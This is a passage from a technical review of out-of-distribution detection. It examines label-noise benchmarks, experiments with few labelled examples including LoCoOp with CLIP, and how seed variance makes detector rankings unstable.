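The calculation assumes that both numbers come from the same network, but there is reason to doubt this. *HamBR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026), another preprint of May 2026 by an overlapping group, reports the same AUROC (69.7%) and FPR95 (64.1%) for DivideMix with 20% noise, but an accuracy of 79.5%. The detection results for UNICON, RRL and ProMix also agree between the two preprints, while the accuracies differ by up to 22 points at this noise rate. *HamBR* describes a restricted set-up with a pretrained network and 30 epochs of training.

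If the DivideMix network that produced the detection results had the lower accuracy, it misclassified one in five ID images, and those mistakes could explain much more of the low AUROC. The network would then no longer be an example of high accuracy with poor detection.

Other entries also look like copying errors. Five of the six methods tested on human-labelled CIFAR-10 have the same AUROC, to one decimal place, for the label sets with 9% and 17% noise, which is unlikely for separately trained networks. In the breakdown by confidence for CIFAR-100 with 50% noise, only 32.4% of the test images are correctly classified, whereas the least accurate method in the main benchmark reaches 58.4%. The benchmark needs to be repeated independently before anyone relies on its rankings.

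### Virtual outliers as a remedy

As a partial remedy, Mao and colleagues propose virtual margin regularisation (VMR), which they add mainly to PSSCL. VMR creates artificial feature vectors near class boundaries and trains the network to give them lower energy scores than it gives ID images judged to be correctly labelled. It does not need real OOD images.

The preprint leaves out the exact formulation, but Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *GAMR*, describe a closely related method in detail. They collect the features of training images whose labels have looked correct for several epochs and take the smallest and largest value in each dimension. Within the resulting box they draw random points and keep those that are farther than a threshold $\tau$ from every class mean. With $E$ for the energy (the negative of the energy score) and $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the added loss is

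$$\mathcal L_{\text{virtual}}=\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log(1-\sigma(E))\big]+\mathbb E_{\text{virtual}}\big[-\log\sigma(E)\big]$$

A virtual point with an energy score of 7 has a loss of about 7, so training pushes its score below zero. *HamBR* places its virtual points differently, starting them midway between two class means and using a simulated physical process to move them towards regions with few ID features.

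Adding VMR to PSSCL raises AUROC on far OOD images by 2.4 to 6.2 points on CIFAR-10 with synthetic noise, and accuracy by 0.5 to 2.2 points. With the human labels that are 9% wrong, AUROC rises from 82.6% to 96.2%. PSSCL misclassified only 7% of the test images with these labels, so those images can account for at most 7 of the 13.6 points gained. The 82.6% figure is also one of the entries that are identical for two label sets. Mao and colleagues say that near OOD detection improved less consistently.

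These gains are uncertain for the same reason as the benchmark. The accuracies for PSSCL with VMR match those that *GAMR* reports for its own method, while the detection results almost exactly match those of *HamBR*. At 20% and 50% noise, the other two preprints list the detection results that *GAMR* reports for its own method as those of plain PSSCL. It is therefore unclear which training procedure produced which number, and how much any of them improves on PSSCL.

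VMR trains directly on the energy later used as the detection score, so an improvement in that score may not carry over to a kNN or Mahalanobis detector.

### Other recent methods

*Holistic Reliability Propagation* (2026) tests another noise-robust training method on the same five far OOD sets. The method detects OOD images best on CIFAR-10 with 20% and 50% uniform label noise and on CIFAR-100 with 20% noise, but LongReMix is slightly better on CIFAR-100 with 50% noise.

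An earlier method also trained for both goals. Wei, Tao and colleagues (2021), in *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise*, added images from outside the known classes to the training set and gave them random labels that kept changing. The network cannot memorise these labels, and it learns to make less confident predictions on such images. The paper reported better OOD detection even with noisy labels, but the method requires a collection of outside images.

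Some of this literature uses "out-of-distribution" (OOD) to mean unwanted images within the training set. In *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) identify such images and train the network on which classes they do not belong to. This method cleans up training, but it does not by itself show how well a detector recognises OOD inputs after deployment.

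### Differences between the two tests

Both comparisons test DivideMix on CIFAR-10 with 50% uniform noise. Its AUROC on far OOD images is 92.6% in the tests by Al Azad and Ibrahim but 77.2% in those by Mao and colleagues. Al Azad and Ibrahim's DivideMix networks had the higher AUROC even though their accuracy was unusually low wherever it is reported.

The choice of score may explain much of the gap. Al Azad and Ibrahim used kNN for DivideMix, whereas Mao and colleagues used energy. With ordinary training at the same noise rate, Al Azad and Ibrahim measured an AUROC of 88.4% for kNN and 71.0% for energy. On these networks, changing the score improved detection more than most of the training methods did. But Mao and colleagues report, without giving numbers, that other detectors, including a nearest-neighbour score, did not beat energy in selected tests. The two studies also used different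 networks and some different OOD sets.

Neither comparison shows how much results vary between seeds. Both include uniform noise and human labels, but only the one by Mao and colleagues covers class-dependent noise and near OOD images.

### The new settings

Noise-robust methods add more hyperparameters to tune. Al Azad and Ibrahim tried five values of $\lambda$ between 0.0001 and 0.1 but do not say which data they used to compare them. They also tried two noise-robust losses and two distance scores, and their main tables show the best combinations. If they made these choices using the test images, the results are somewhat too favourable.

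Mao and colleagues used no OOD data for training, for setting thresholds or for choosing which saved network to test, so their results do not depend on OOD tuning images. They do not report the hyperparameters of the seven training methods, so readers cannot tell whether their values depended on clean labels.

The related preprints suggest such a dependence. For CIFAR-100, *GAMR* reports the best test accuracy, which can be identified only with correct test labels. It also varies the threshold $\tau$ and calls the method robust because accuracy stayed between 95.2% and 95.9%. The highest accuracy in this sweep is also the main result for CIFAR-10 with 80% noise. The method of sampling the virtual points affected accuracy far more. With 20% noise, accuracy was 97.2% with uniform sampling and 82.7% with Gaussian sampling. Neither sweep measured OOD detection.

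A user could instead try to find and correct the wrong labels before training. But *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) notes that most methods for finding them have hyperparameters besides their decision threshold, and that the settings used to train the underlying classifier are also crucial.

Choosing a training method by accuracy can worsen OOD detection, even with a clean validation set. On human-labelled CIFAR-100, a user choosing this way among the existing methods in Al Azad and Ibrahim's comparison would have picked SCE. The kNN detector would then have accepted 46.1% of the OOD images, compared with 43.2% after ordinary training.

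## Experiments with few labelled examples

A user may have too little labelled data to train the classifier, to fit the detector or to tune the detector. Researchers describe experiments on all three as tests with little data, but results from one do not carry over to the others. For example, a detector that needs only a small fitting set can still fail if the classifier was trained on few labelled examples.

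In 2018, Lee and colleagues shrank both the classifier's training set and the data used to fit the detector, but apparently left the tuning set at full size. Most later experiments change one of the three at a time.

### Fewer labels for the classifier

*Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) keeps the class labels of only every tenth CIFAR training image, which leaves about 500 labelled images per class for CIFAR-10 and about 50 for CIFAR-100. The other images stay in the training set, marked as in-distribution but without a class.

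They compared two methods that also train on OOD images, so neither is post-hoc. The OOD training images came from OpenImages, a large collection of varied photographs, and the OOD test images came from other collections. The first method, outlier exposure, trains a classifier to recognise the class $y$ of each ID image and to give all $K$ classes the same probability on OOD images:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{exposure}}=\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}\Big[-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\Big]$$

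Its score is MSP. The other method adds one output to an ordinary classifier. This output, the discriminator, gives the probability $d(x)$ that an image is ID, and it has its own loss:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{disc}}=\mathbb E_{\text{ID}}\big[-\log d(x)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\text{OOD}}\big[-\log(1-d(x))\big]$$

Only the loss for outlier exposure uses the class $y$, so the discriminator can learn from every ID image, whereas outlier exposure can use only the labelled tenth. The images without a class label must still be known to be ID. If OOD images were mixed in, the discriminator would learn to classify such images as ID.

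The table shows FPR95 in percent. The mean covers seven OOD test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100, including two kinds of artificial noise. The near OOD set is the other CIFAR dataset. "MSP" and "combined" use the classifier that shares its features with the discriminator. The combined score is $d(x)$ multiplied by the highest class probability.

| ID data | Score | Mean: all labels | Mean: 10% | Near OOD: all labels | Near OOD: 10% | SVHN: all labels | SVHN: 10% |
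|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier exposure | 15.2 | 86.4 | 54.1 | 86.5 | 9.6 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Discriminator | 19.6 | 28.4 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 4.7 | 33.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | MSP | 29.3 | 71.3 | 58.6 | 78.2 | 28.0 | 79.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Combined | 16.0 | 29.7 | 58.8 | 70.9 | 8.6 | 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier exposure | 35.0 | 80.4 | 84.6 | 92.9 | 47.4 | 96.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | Discriminator | 31.9 | 54.9 | 95.3 | 93.1 | 10.8 | 73.4 |
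| CIFAR-100 | MSP | 67.2 | 77.3 | 82.1 | 87.6 | 71.1 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | Combined | 33.0 | 70.8 | 82.7 | 88.6 | 37.3 | 76.6 |

With all the labels, outlier exposure performs about as well as the discriminator. With a tenth of the labels on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure accepts 95.7% of the house-number images and the discriminator accepts 33.9%, while random scores would accept 95%.

Part of this difference follows from what the two methods compute. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ideal classifier trained with outlier exposure (for $\lambda=1$ and equal numbers of ID and OOD images) has the score

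$$d(x)\Big[\max_y p(y\mid x,\text{ID})-\frac1K\Big]+\frac1K$$

where $p(y\mid x,\text{ID})$ is the probability of class $y$ for an image known to be ID. Suppose there are ten classes. An ID image has a $d$ of 0.9, but its class is unclear, with a highest class probability of 0.3. An OOD image has a $d$ of 0.3 and looks exactly like one of the classes, with a class probability of 1. The discriminator ranks them correctly. Outlier exposure gives the ID image 0.28 and the OOD image 0.37. A classifier that has seen few labels is unsure about more ID images, so such mistakes should become more common.

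This can't be the whole explanation, because outlier exposure also failed on new images from OpenImages, the collection that had supplied its OOD training images. On CIFAR-10 it accepted 76.0% of them as ID, up from 3.5% with all labels. With so few ID training images, the network may have learned to treat anything unlike them as OOD, including new ID images.

The comparison also favours the discriminator, because it trained on ten times as many ID images. Training a discriminator on the labelled tenth alone would show how much of its lead comes from the extra images. It would also be useful to test outlier exposure with guessed labels for the remaining images. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran neither test, and they don't report how much the results vary between training runs.

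The MSP rows are closer to a test of labels alone, because the network trains on the same ID images in both cases. On CIFAR-10, the network's accuracy falls from 95.3% to 86.7%, but the average share of OOD images that MSP accepts (FPR95) rises from 29.3% to 71.3%. FPR95 is especially sensitive because its threshold probably falls among the scores of the 13% of ID images that the network misclassifies.

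The discriminator also did worse with a tenth of the labels than with none. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a separate discriminator without class labels, and its mean FPR95 was 23.5% on CIFAR-10 and 32.5% on CIFAR-100, compared with 28.4% and 54.9% for the one trained with a tenth of the labels. The training schedule may be the cause. It used each labelled image 1,000 times and each of the others 111 times, so the labelled tenth made up half of the ID training images. The network may have memorised the labelled images, which would damage the features that the discriminator shares with the classifier.

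The choice of OOD training images also affected the results. Bitterwolf and colleagues replaced OpenImages with 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection since withdrawn because of offensive content. The discriminator with a tenth of the labels then had a mean FPR95 of 16.5% on CIFAR-10 and 49.8% on CIFAR-100. Outlier exposure still did poorly, at 88.5% and 91.5%.

### When labels should help in theory

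*When and How Does In-Distribution Label Help Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Du, Sun and Li, 2024) compares training with all class labels to training with none. It derives a mathematical bound on how much the labels help, which suggests that labels help most with near OOD inputs.

Du and colleagues describe the training data as a network of links between images. Without labels, two images have a strong link if random cropping, blurring and colour changes are likely to produce both from the same original. Labels add links between images of the same class. The researchers compute features from the $k$ most important eigenvectors of the matrix of link strengths. They compute an OOD image's features from its links to the ID images. They then ask how well a straight boundary in feature space can separate ID from OOD images.

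Let $\bar R$ be an upper bound on the error of the best such boundary. For $N$ ID and $M$ OOD images, they show that

$$\bar R_{\text{no labels}}-\bar R_{\text{labels}}\;\ge\;\frac{C\phi}{N+M}\Big[1+\lVert B\rVert^2\big(2N^2-\lVert A\rVert^2\big)\Big]\lVert q\rVert^2$$

Here $A$ holds the links among ID images without labels, $B$ holds the links between OOD and ID images, and $q$ holds the links between each ID image and the labelled images of each class. The squared norms are sums of squared entries, $\phi$ is the weight given to the labels, and $C$ is a positive constant. The guaranteed benefit grows when OOD images are linked more strongly to ID images, when links among ID images without labels are weaker, and when links to labelled images are stronger.

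Du and colleagues note that $2N^2-\lVert A\rVert^2$ is always positive. Under their assumptions, labels therefore always help, so the formula does not identify cases where labels are useless or harmful. A larger guaranteed benefit also may not mean a larger actual benefit, particularly because both $\bar R$ terms are upper bounds on errors.

The assumptions are demanding:

- The $k$-th largest eigenvalue of $A$ must be more than $k$ times the next one. Du and colleagues used 512 features in their experiments, which would require a drop by a factor of more than 512. They report checking this assumption on simulated and real data.
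- Each class's column of $q$ must be a combination of the top $k$ eigenvectors and must stay the same when each eigenvector's share is divided by its eigenvalue. Taken literally, this allows only eigenvectors with an eigenvalue of 1. The links without labels would then already divide the images into separate groups, unless every image had the same link to a given class.
- The derivation treats the labels as a small change to the links. It uses the rate at which the error bound falls when $\phi$ first rises above zero.
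- The numbers of ID and OOD images must be large.

Du and colleagues tested the prediction by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 three times with labels and three times without, then fitting a linear classifier to separate ID from OOD images. When they fitted the classifier using OOD images from the same dataset as the test images, training the ResNet with labels raised AUROC on CIFAR-10, the near set, from 85.9% to 89.0%. On SVHN, AUROC was already 99.96% without labels, so labels could hardly improve it.

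When the linear classifier was trained on other OOD images, labels again raised AUROC most on the near set, by 12.3 points. But FPR95 fell less on the near set, by 3.5 points (from 94.5% to 91.1%), than on the five far sets, where it fell by an average of 7.4 points. At least in this experiment, whether labels help more with near OOD inputs depends on the measure.

Bitterwolf and colleagues' results fit the prediction better, although their method trains on OOD images. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, the separate discriminator without labels accepted 83.8% of near OOD images, and the combined score with all labels accepted 58.8%. On SVHN, the discriminator accepted 6.2% and the combined score 8.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, labels lowered FPR95 on near OOD images from 96.5% to 82.7% but raised it on SVHN from 14.3% to 37.3%. Labels can therefore make far OOD detection worse, which the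 bound does not account for.

Neither the formula nor the experiments of Du and colleagues show how many labels are enough. The weight $\phi$ describes how strongly training uses the labels, not what share of the images is labelled.

### Fewer examples to fit the detector

Sun and colleagues, who developed the kNN detector, varied only the set of images used to fit it. They trained a ResNet-50 on all of ImageNet, then stored the features of a random 1%, 10%, 50% or 100% of the training images, with five random seeds. The smallest sample contains about 12,800 images, or an average of 13 per class.

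The average results for the full set and the smallest sample are very close. All values are percentages. "Contrastive" means that training used the class labels to pull images of the same class together in feature space.

| Training | FPR95: all stored | FPR95: 1% stored | AUROC: all stored | AUROC: 1% stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.7 | 54.3 | 84.4 | 84.6 |
| Contrastive | 38.5 | 39.2 | 90.9 | 90.6 |

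The largest rise in FPR95 on any single OOD collection was 1.4 points, on Textures with the contrastive network. The kNN detector is therefore robust in the strict sense to a smaller fitting set, for samples down to 1% of ImageNet when the number of neighbours is reduced in proportion.

This result is useful mainly for saving memory and time. Every stored feature came from a network trained on 1.28 million labelled images, so the test gives little evidence about a user who has only 13 labelled images per class. The result also doesn't extend to a ten-class problem, where 13 images per class would mean 130 stored vectors, because the total number of vectors matters more for the kNN distance than the number per class.

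Sun and colleagues report their Mahalanobis-based comparison only for the full set of training images. Its covariance matrix for this network's 2,048 features would be harder to estimate from 1% of the images. The estimated variances would range from about 0.34 to 2.0 times the true value, by the earlier calculation for features with equal variances. They warn that inverting the matrix can be numerically unstable, but did not measure how its accuracy depends on the sample size.

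Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared fitting the Mahalanobis detector with many noisy labels and with few clean ones. This is the closest evidence on how sample size affects that detector, but it doesn't isolate the effect either, because the amount of label noise also differs.

### Fewer examples to tune the detector

Liang and colleagues kept the network fixed and changed only the number of images used to tune ODIN, from 200 to 2,000. About 1,000 were enough, which is plausible given the size of the sampling error. If a setting has a true FPR95 of 7.5%, the value measured on 200 OOD images has a standard error of 1.9 points, ignoring the error in the threshold. With 1,000 images, it falls to 0.8 points.

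A few hundred images are usually enough to detect a difference of about 7 points, like the one the perturbation made on resized Tiny ImageNet images. They are not enough to distinguish reliably between neighbouring perturbation sizes, but choosing the wrong one makes little difference to performance.

Setting the threshold also requires ID images. A threshold that accepts 95% of 200 ID images rejects only ten of them, so the share of new ID images it accepts has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points.

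In this test, the tuning images came from the same OOD collection as the test images. The test therefore measures only how much detection performance drops when there are few OOD images to tune on, and doesn't cover the effect of tuning on images from a different source.

### Few labels with a pretrained model

Users with few labels often start from a model already trained on much more data, such as CLIP. CLIP was trained on images and their captions to produce similar vectors for an image and a text that describes it. A user can then classify an image without any labelled examples by comparing its vector with the vectors for texts that contain the class names, such as "a photo of a cat".

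The same similarities can also be used for OOD detection. MCM divides them by a temperature, applies a softmax and uses the largest probability as the score. GL-MCM adds to this score the highest such probability from any single region of the image, which helps when an ID image also shows other objects.

Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, tested how far a few labelled images per class improve these scores. They started from CoOp, an earlier method that leaves CLIP itself unchanged and replaces the words around the class name with 16 learned vectors. LoCoOp adds a penalty for responding to backgrounds:

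1. Divide a labelled image into a 14 × 14 grid and compute the class probabilities for each region.
2. Select the regions where the correct class is not among the 200 most likely of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.
3. Train the vectors to recognise the class from the whole image and to spread the class probabilities evenly in the selected regions.

A photograph of a dog on grass thus supplies its own OOD examples, and the learned vectors should stop linking grass with dogs.

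Miyai and colleagues used iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as OOD sets. This table shows the average FPR95 across these four sets, and AUROC for the best combination, all in percent. The results with labelled images are averages of three runs.

| Labelled images per class | CoOp, MCM | LoCoOp, MCM | CoOp, GL-MCM | LoCoOp, GL-MCM | AUROC: LoCoOp, GL-MCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain CLIP) | 42.8 | 42.8 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 90.8 |
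| 1 | 44.8 | 40.2 | 36.6 | 33.5 | 92.1 |
| 2 | 41.9 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 32.3 | 92.5 |
| 4 | 40.4 | 37.0 | 33.8 | 29.6 | 93.0 |
| 8 | 38.5 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 28.2 | 93.3 |
| 16 | 36.8 | 34.0 | 30.7 | 28.7 | 93.5 |

With one labelled image per class, CoOp does slightly worse than plain CLIP with either score, while LoCoOp does better than plain CLIP. Increasing the number of images per class from one to eight lowers LoCoOp's FPR95 with GL-MCM by another 5.3 points, but using 16 does not lower it further.

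LoCoOp's effect again varies between OOD sets, which the averages don't show. On iNaturalist, plain CLIP with GL-MCM has an FPR95 of 15.2%. LoCoOp raises it to 24.6% with one image per class and to 16.1% with 16. On Textures, LoCoOp lowers FPR95 from 57.9% to 49.9% with one image and to 42.3% with 16. Judging by FPR95, a user who expects unfamiliar plants and animals would do better without the labelled images.

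Miyai and colleagues do not report the spread over the three runs. This matters most with one image per class, where the result could depend on which images are drawn. CoOp's FPR95 with GL-MCM rises by 0.3 points from one image to two, and LoCoOp's rises by 0.5 points from eight to 16. Changes this small may well be due to chance.

Miyai and colleagues call it remarkable that LoCoOp with one image per class outperforms detectors on CLIP networks fine-tuned with all of ImageNet, about 1,000 images per class. The kNN detector on such a network had an FPR95 of 42.2%, compared with 33.5% for LoCoOp. But the strongest of these detectors, NPOS, had an FPR95 of 37.9% in its developers' tests and 42.2% when Miyai and colleagues ran it with the same MCM score. This 4.3-point difference between implementations is almost as large as LoCoOp's gain from using 16 images per class instead of one.

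Better detection did not come with better classification. The fine-tuned networks classified about 79.6% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 67.0% for plain CLIP. LoCoOp reached 66.9% with one training image per class and 71.7% with 16. Someone who needs both good detection and accurate classification might have to run two models.

With one image per class, LoCoOp still learns from 1,000 images on ImageNet, because all 1,000 classes share the same 16 learned vectors. A problem with ten classes would provide only ten images. Miyai and colleagues also tested ImageNet-100, where LoCoOp had an FPR95 of 10.8% and CoOp 13.8% with GL-MCM, but they used 16 images per class, or 1,600 in total.

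CLIP's pretraining limits how far the results apply. Its training data may have included many pictures of the OOD classes with their names, so these classes may be new only to the ImageNet task. Users with medical scans or machine parts, which are rarer on the web, can't count on the same advantage. The experiments also used the standard far-OOD sets for ImageNet and no near-OOD set.

LoCoOp's developers varied one of its settings, the cutoff of 200 classes, and found little change except at extreme values, such as treating every region as background. They tested on the four OOD test sets with 16 images per class, so it is unknown whether LoCoOp's settings matter more with only one image per class. These results date from 2023, so newer methods may do better.

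### The missing repeat of the 2018 test

None of these experiments repeats the test in which Lee and colleagues trained a ResNet on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed labels but kept the images, Sun and colleagues shrank only the fitting set, and Miyai and colleagues relied on a pretrained model. No independent replication that varies training set size across several seeds and data sets seems to be available, though one may exist.

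Repeating the experiment would require training new networks at every training-set size, with several random draws of the images and several seeds for each draw. At each size, the experimenters could fit the detector once on the small training set and once on all available ID images. The difference between the two results would isolate the effect of the small fitting set. Any decline that remains when the detector is fitted on all the images would come from the network.

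Training sets of about 50 to 100 CIFAR-10 images per class would be especially informative for a Mahalanobis detector with 512 features, because the covariance matrix first becomes invertible in that range. The experimenters would also need to fix the layer weights in advance or give every detector the same small tuning set, so that extensive tuning cannot make up for poor features.

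## Repeated runs and the stability of rankings

Training a network twice with the same recipe but different seeds gives two different networks, because the seed determines the initial weights and the order of the training images. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on a network trained with clean labels and 88% on one trained with noisy labels. If changing the seed alone can move AUROC by 2 points, this difference is little evidence that the noisy labels affected the detector. A claim that a detector is robust, or that it beats another, therefore needs results from several networks for each condition compared.

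Averaging over a few runs only modestly reduces the chance of ranking two detectors wrongly. Suppose detector A's AUROC is on average 1 point higher than detector B's, and each varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If experimenters train one separate network for each detector, B scores higher in 41% of comparisons. If they average over five networks for each detector, B still scores higher in 30%.

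Many papers nevertheless report single runs. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024), for example, gives no error bars and uses one seed for its data splits, on the grounds that its results involve very little randomness. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) states that the seed does not affect its results. Such statements can be correct for a post-hoc detector on a fixed network, which computes the same score every time, but they don't cover the effects of retraining the network.

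### How often each method wins

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) measured how chance affects the results of a common type of test, the open-set simulation. Experimenters pick some of a data set's classes at random, train a network on them and treat the remaining classes as OOD. They usually repeat this up to five times and average the results. But there are about $5\times10^{290}$ ways to choose 600 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and nobody had shown that five repeats are enough.

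The researchers first tested MSP on MNIST, with five fixed class splits and 100 seeds for each. AUROC differed between splits, as expected, but it also varied considerably between seeds within a single split.

They then tested five methods on collections of colour images: MSP, MSP with a temperature, ODIN, OpenMax and Monte Carlo dropout, which averages several predictions made with random units switched off. The procedure imitates many research groups that each run the usual small experiment:

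1. Run 1,000 open-set simulations per data set and record every method's results.
2. Draw five results at random for each method and average them.
3. Note which method has the highest average.
4. Repeat the second and third steps 10,000 times and count how often each method wins.

Five simulations were not enough to rank the methods reliably, since no method won nearly every time. ODIN usually had the highest chance of winning, but MSP with a temperature and OpenMax also won often, on all data sets and with all metrics. The most extreme case was Tiny ImageNet with AUPR-OUT (the area under the precision–recall curve when OOD inputs count as the positives), where every method, including plain MSP, won more than 15% of the time. The best of the five methods therefore won less than 40% of the time in that case, compared with the 20% expected by pure chance.

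The 10,000 repetitions make these percentages precise, but they add no new networks. The percentages all come from the same 1,000 simulations, which used one architecture, the ResNet-18, and one set of hyperparameters. Within that set-up, ODIN, OpenMax and MSP with a temperature still usually beat the other two methods when the comparison is repeated, but the order among these three changes.

Kirchheim and colleagues also measured how many simulations Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, needed to find a difference in AUROC at the 5% level. Five or fewer were enough for only six pairings of methods and data sets, and 1,000 were too few for several others. If the researchers applied the test after every added simulation and stopped at the first significant result, the actual false-positive rate is above 5%, and some of the smaller counts may be too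 low.

On the other hand, Welch's test treats the two methods' results as unrelated, which makes it less sensitive than it could be. Post-hoc detectors can all run on the same network, so a hard class split or an unlucky seed often affects them together. If two detectors' results each have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average difference over $n$ shared runs is

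$$\text{Var}(\bar\Delta)=\frac{2\sigma^2(1-\rho)}{n}$$

In the example with a true difference of 1 point, an experimenter who tests the detectors on separate networks needs about 140 runs per detector to have an 80% chance of a significant result. If both detectors are tested on the same networks and their results have a correlation of 0.9, about 16 runs are enough.

### Ten networks with the same accuracy

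Open-set simulations change the classes and the seed together. In *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023) changed one detail at a time. They trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet on CIFAR-100, each with ten seeds, and tested seven detectors. Two of the detectors use the local outlier factor (LOF), which compares how densely training features surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours.

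For the ResNet, the table shows the percentage of OOD images that each detector rejected at the usual threshold. The spread is the difference between the best and worst seeds, and the rank columns give each detector's best and worst rank among the seven.

| Detector | SVHN: mean | Spread | Ranks | CIFAR-100: mean | Spread | Ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 25.5 | 7.5 | 1–5 | 28.6 | 4.7 | 3 |
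| Maximum logit | 23.2 | 9.7 | 2–5 | 40.2 | 4.4 | 1–2 |
| Energy | 22.7 | 10.7 | 3–6 | 40.4 | 4.2 | 1–2 |
| kNN | 19.3 | 46.7 | 2–7 | 10.7 | 11.4 | 4–7 |
| Mahalanobis | 26.3 | 39.8 | 2–6 | 13.5 | 12.3 | 4–5 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 37.7 | 50.0 | 1–4 | 9.9 | 5.0 | 5–6 |
| LOF, cosine | 17.9 | 28.3 | 1–7 | 8.4 | 4.0 | 6–7 |

Classification accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 points across these ten networks, but with SVHN as the OOD set, the AUROC of kNN had a standard deviation of 14.9 points and a spread of 50. Szyc and colleagues suggest that different seeds produce similar class boundaries but arrange the features differently, which would explain why detectors that use features vary more than those that use logits. Testing kNN and MSP on the same networks therefore removes less of the chance variation from their comparison, because most of that variation affects only kNN.

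They conclude that one could produce almost any ranking by choosing the seed. That is fair for SVHN but much too strong for CIFAR-100, the near OOD set. With every seed on CIFAR-100, maximum logit and energy took the first two places, MSP came third, and the other four detectors ranked below it. A user choosing a detector for this near OOD problem can rely on the broad ranking, although even the best detectors reject only about 40% of the OOD images.

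Drawing a different sample of OOD test images barely changed AUROC. The standard deviation of kNN's AUROC on SVHN was 0.17 points across such samples, about one-ninetieth of its standard deviation across seeds. An error bar computed from the test images alone can therefore be far too narrow for someone who will train their own network.

The remaining experiments varied other details:

- **Implementation.** Three public versions of a ResNet with about 100 layers had accuracies between 92.9% and 94.5%. The AUROC of maximum logit on SVHN ranged from 70.1% to 89.0%.
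- **Stopping point.** The best detector on SVHN depended on the epoch at which training ended, although accuracy had levelled off. With the other CIFAR collection as the OOD set, the ranking hardly changed. This is a smaller change than the early stopping under label noise discussed earlier.
- **Augmentation.** Six ways of altering the training images gave accuracies between 83.6% and 94.8% on CIFAR-10. The share of SVHN images that the energy score rejected ranged from 3.7% with blended pairs of images to 62.2% with cropping and padding.
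- **Training and test split.** The researchers pooled the ID images and divided them again. With SVHN as the OOD set, four different detectors could come first, depending on the division.

The augmentation test used only one run per augmentation, so the seed results help in interpreting it. For the energy score, results varied by 58 points across augmentations but only 11 across seeds, so augmentation almost certainly matters. For kNN, the rejected share ranged from 0.1% to 51.2% across augmentations, but it also varied by 47 points across ten seeds with the same augmentation. One run per augmentation is therefore not enough to separate the effect of augmentation on kNN from that of the seed.

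One result from the new splits looks suspicious. With CIFAR-100 as the ID set and CIFAR-10 as the OOD set, the share that maximum logit rejected had a spread of 54 points and a standard deviation of 23 across splits, but a spread of only 2 points across seeds. Values within a 54-point range can have a standard deviation of about 27 at most, so the results across splits must lie mostly near the two ends of the range. This suggests a fault or an unrecorded change in some runs rather than ordinary variation between splits.

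Szyc and colleagues compare these effects with the gaps on an earlier version of the OpenOOD benchmark, where the best detector led the second-best by 0.1 to 2.5 points of AUROC. A lead of that size, measured on single networks, is weak evidence that one detector is better, especially if either detector uses features.

### Text classifiers

Szyc and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT, a language model, with different seeds and again found large changes in the ranking of detectors.

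Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, fine-tuned BERT and two related models with three seeds each. They saved every model at several points between 1,000 and 20,000 training steps and ran the detectors on all saved versions. Once they accounted for this variation, some earlier detectors that had seemed different performed within the same range. Their own detector, TRUSTED, which averages features over all layers, scored about 3 AUROC points higher than the earlier ones and varied less.

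Colombo and colleagues base their conclusions on more than 51,000 configurations, but this number overstates the amount of independent evidence. Versions saved during one training run resemble one another. If $m$ versions from each of $n$ runs have a correlation of $\rho$ within a run, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent results. With three seeds, six saved versions and a correlation of 0.8, the 18 models are worth fewer than four. The design is good for showing that the choice of saved version matters. With only three seeds, it gives a rough estimate at best of how much a new training run would change a given detector's result.

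### Groups of tied winners

Experimenters can report which detectors are too close to separate instead of naming a single winner. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) did this for 22 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They used four ID data sets and two types of network, a VGG-13 trained from scratch and a fine-tuned vision transformer, with five seeds for each combination of network type and training method. The three training methods for the VGG-13 differ in how the network learns to express confidence. They sorted six OOD collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the ID data in CLIP's feature space.

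Their main metric, AUGRC, is calculated by accepting inputs in order of confidence and averaging, over all acceptance rates, the share of all inputs that are both accepted and failures. They compared OOD inputs only with correctly classified ID inputs, so the classifier's mistakes could not affect a detector's score.

The Friedman test turns the results into ranks. Within each block, such as one OOD collection with one ID data set and training method, it ranks the $k$ scores from 1 to $k$. With $n$ blocks and an average rank of $\bar R_j$ for score $j$, the test statistic is

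$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12n}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

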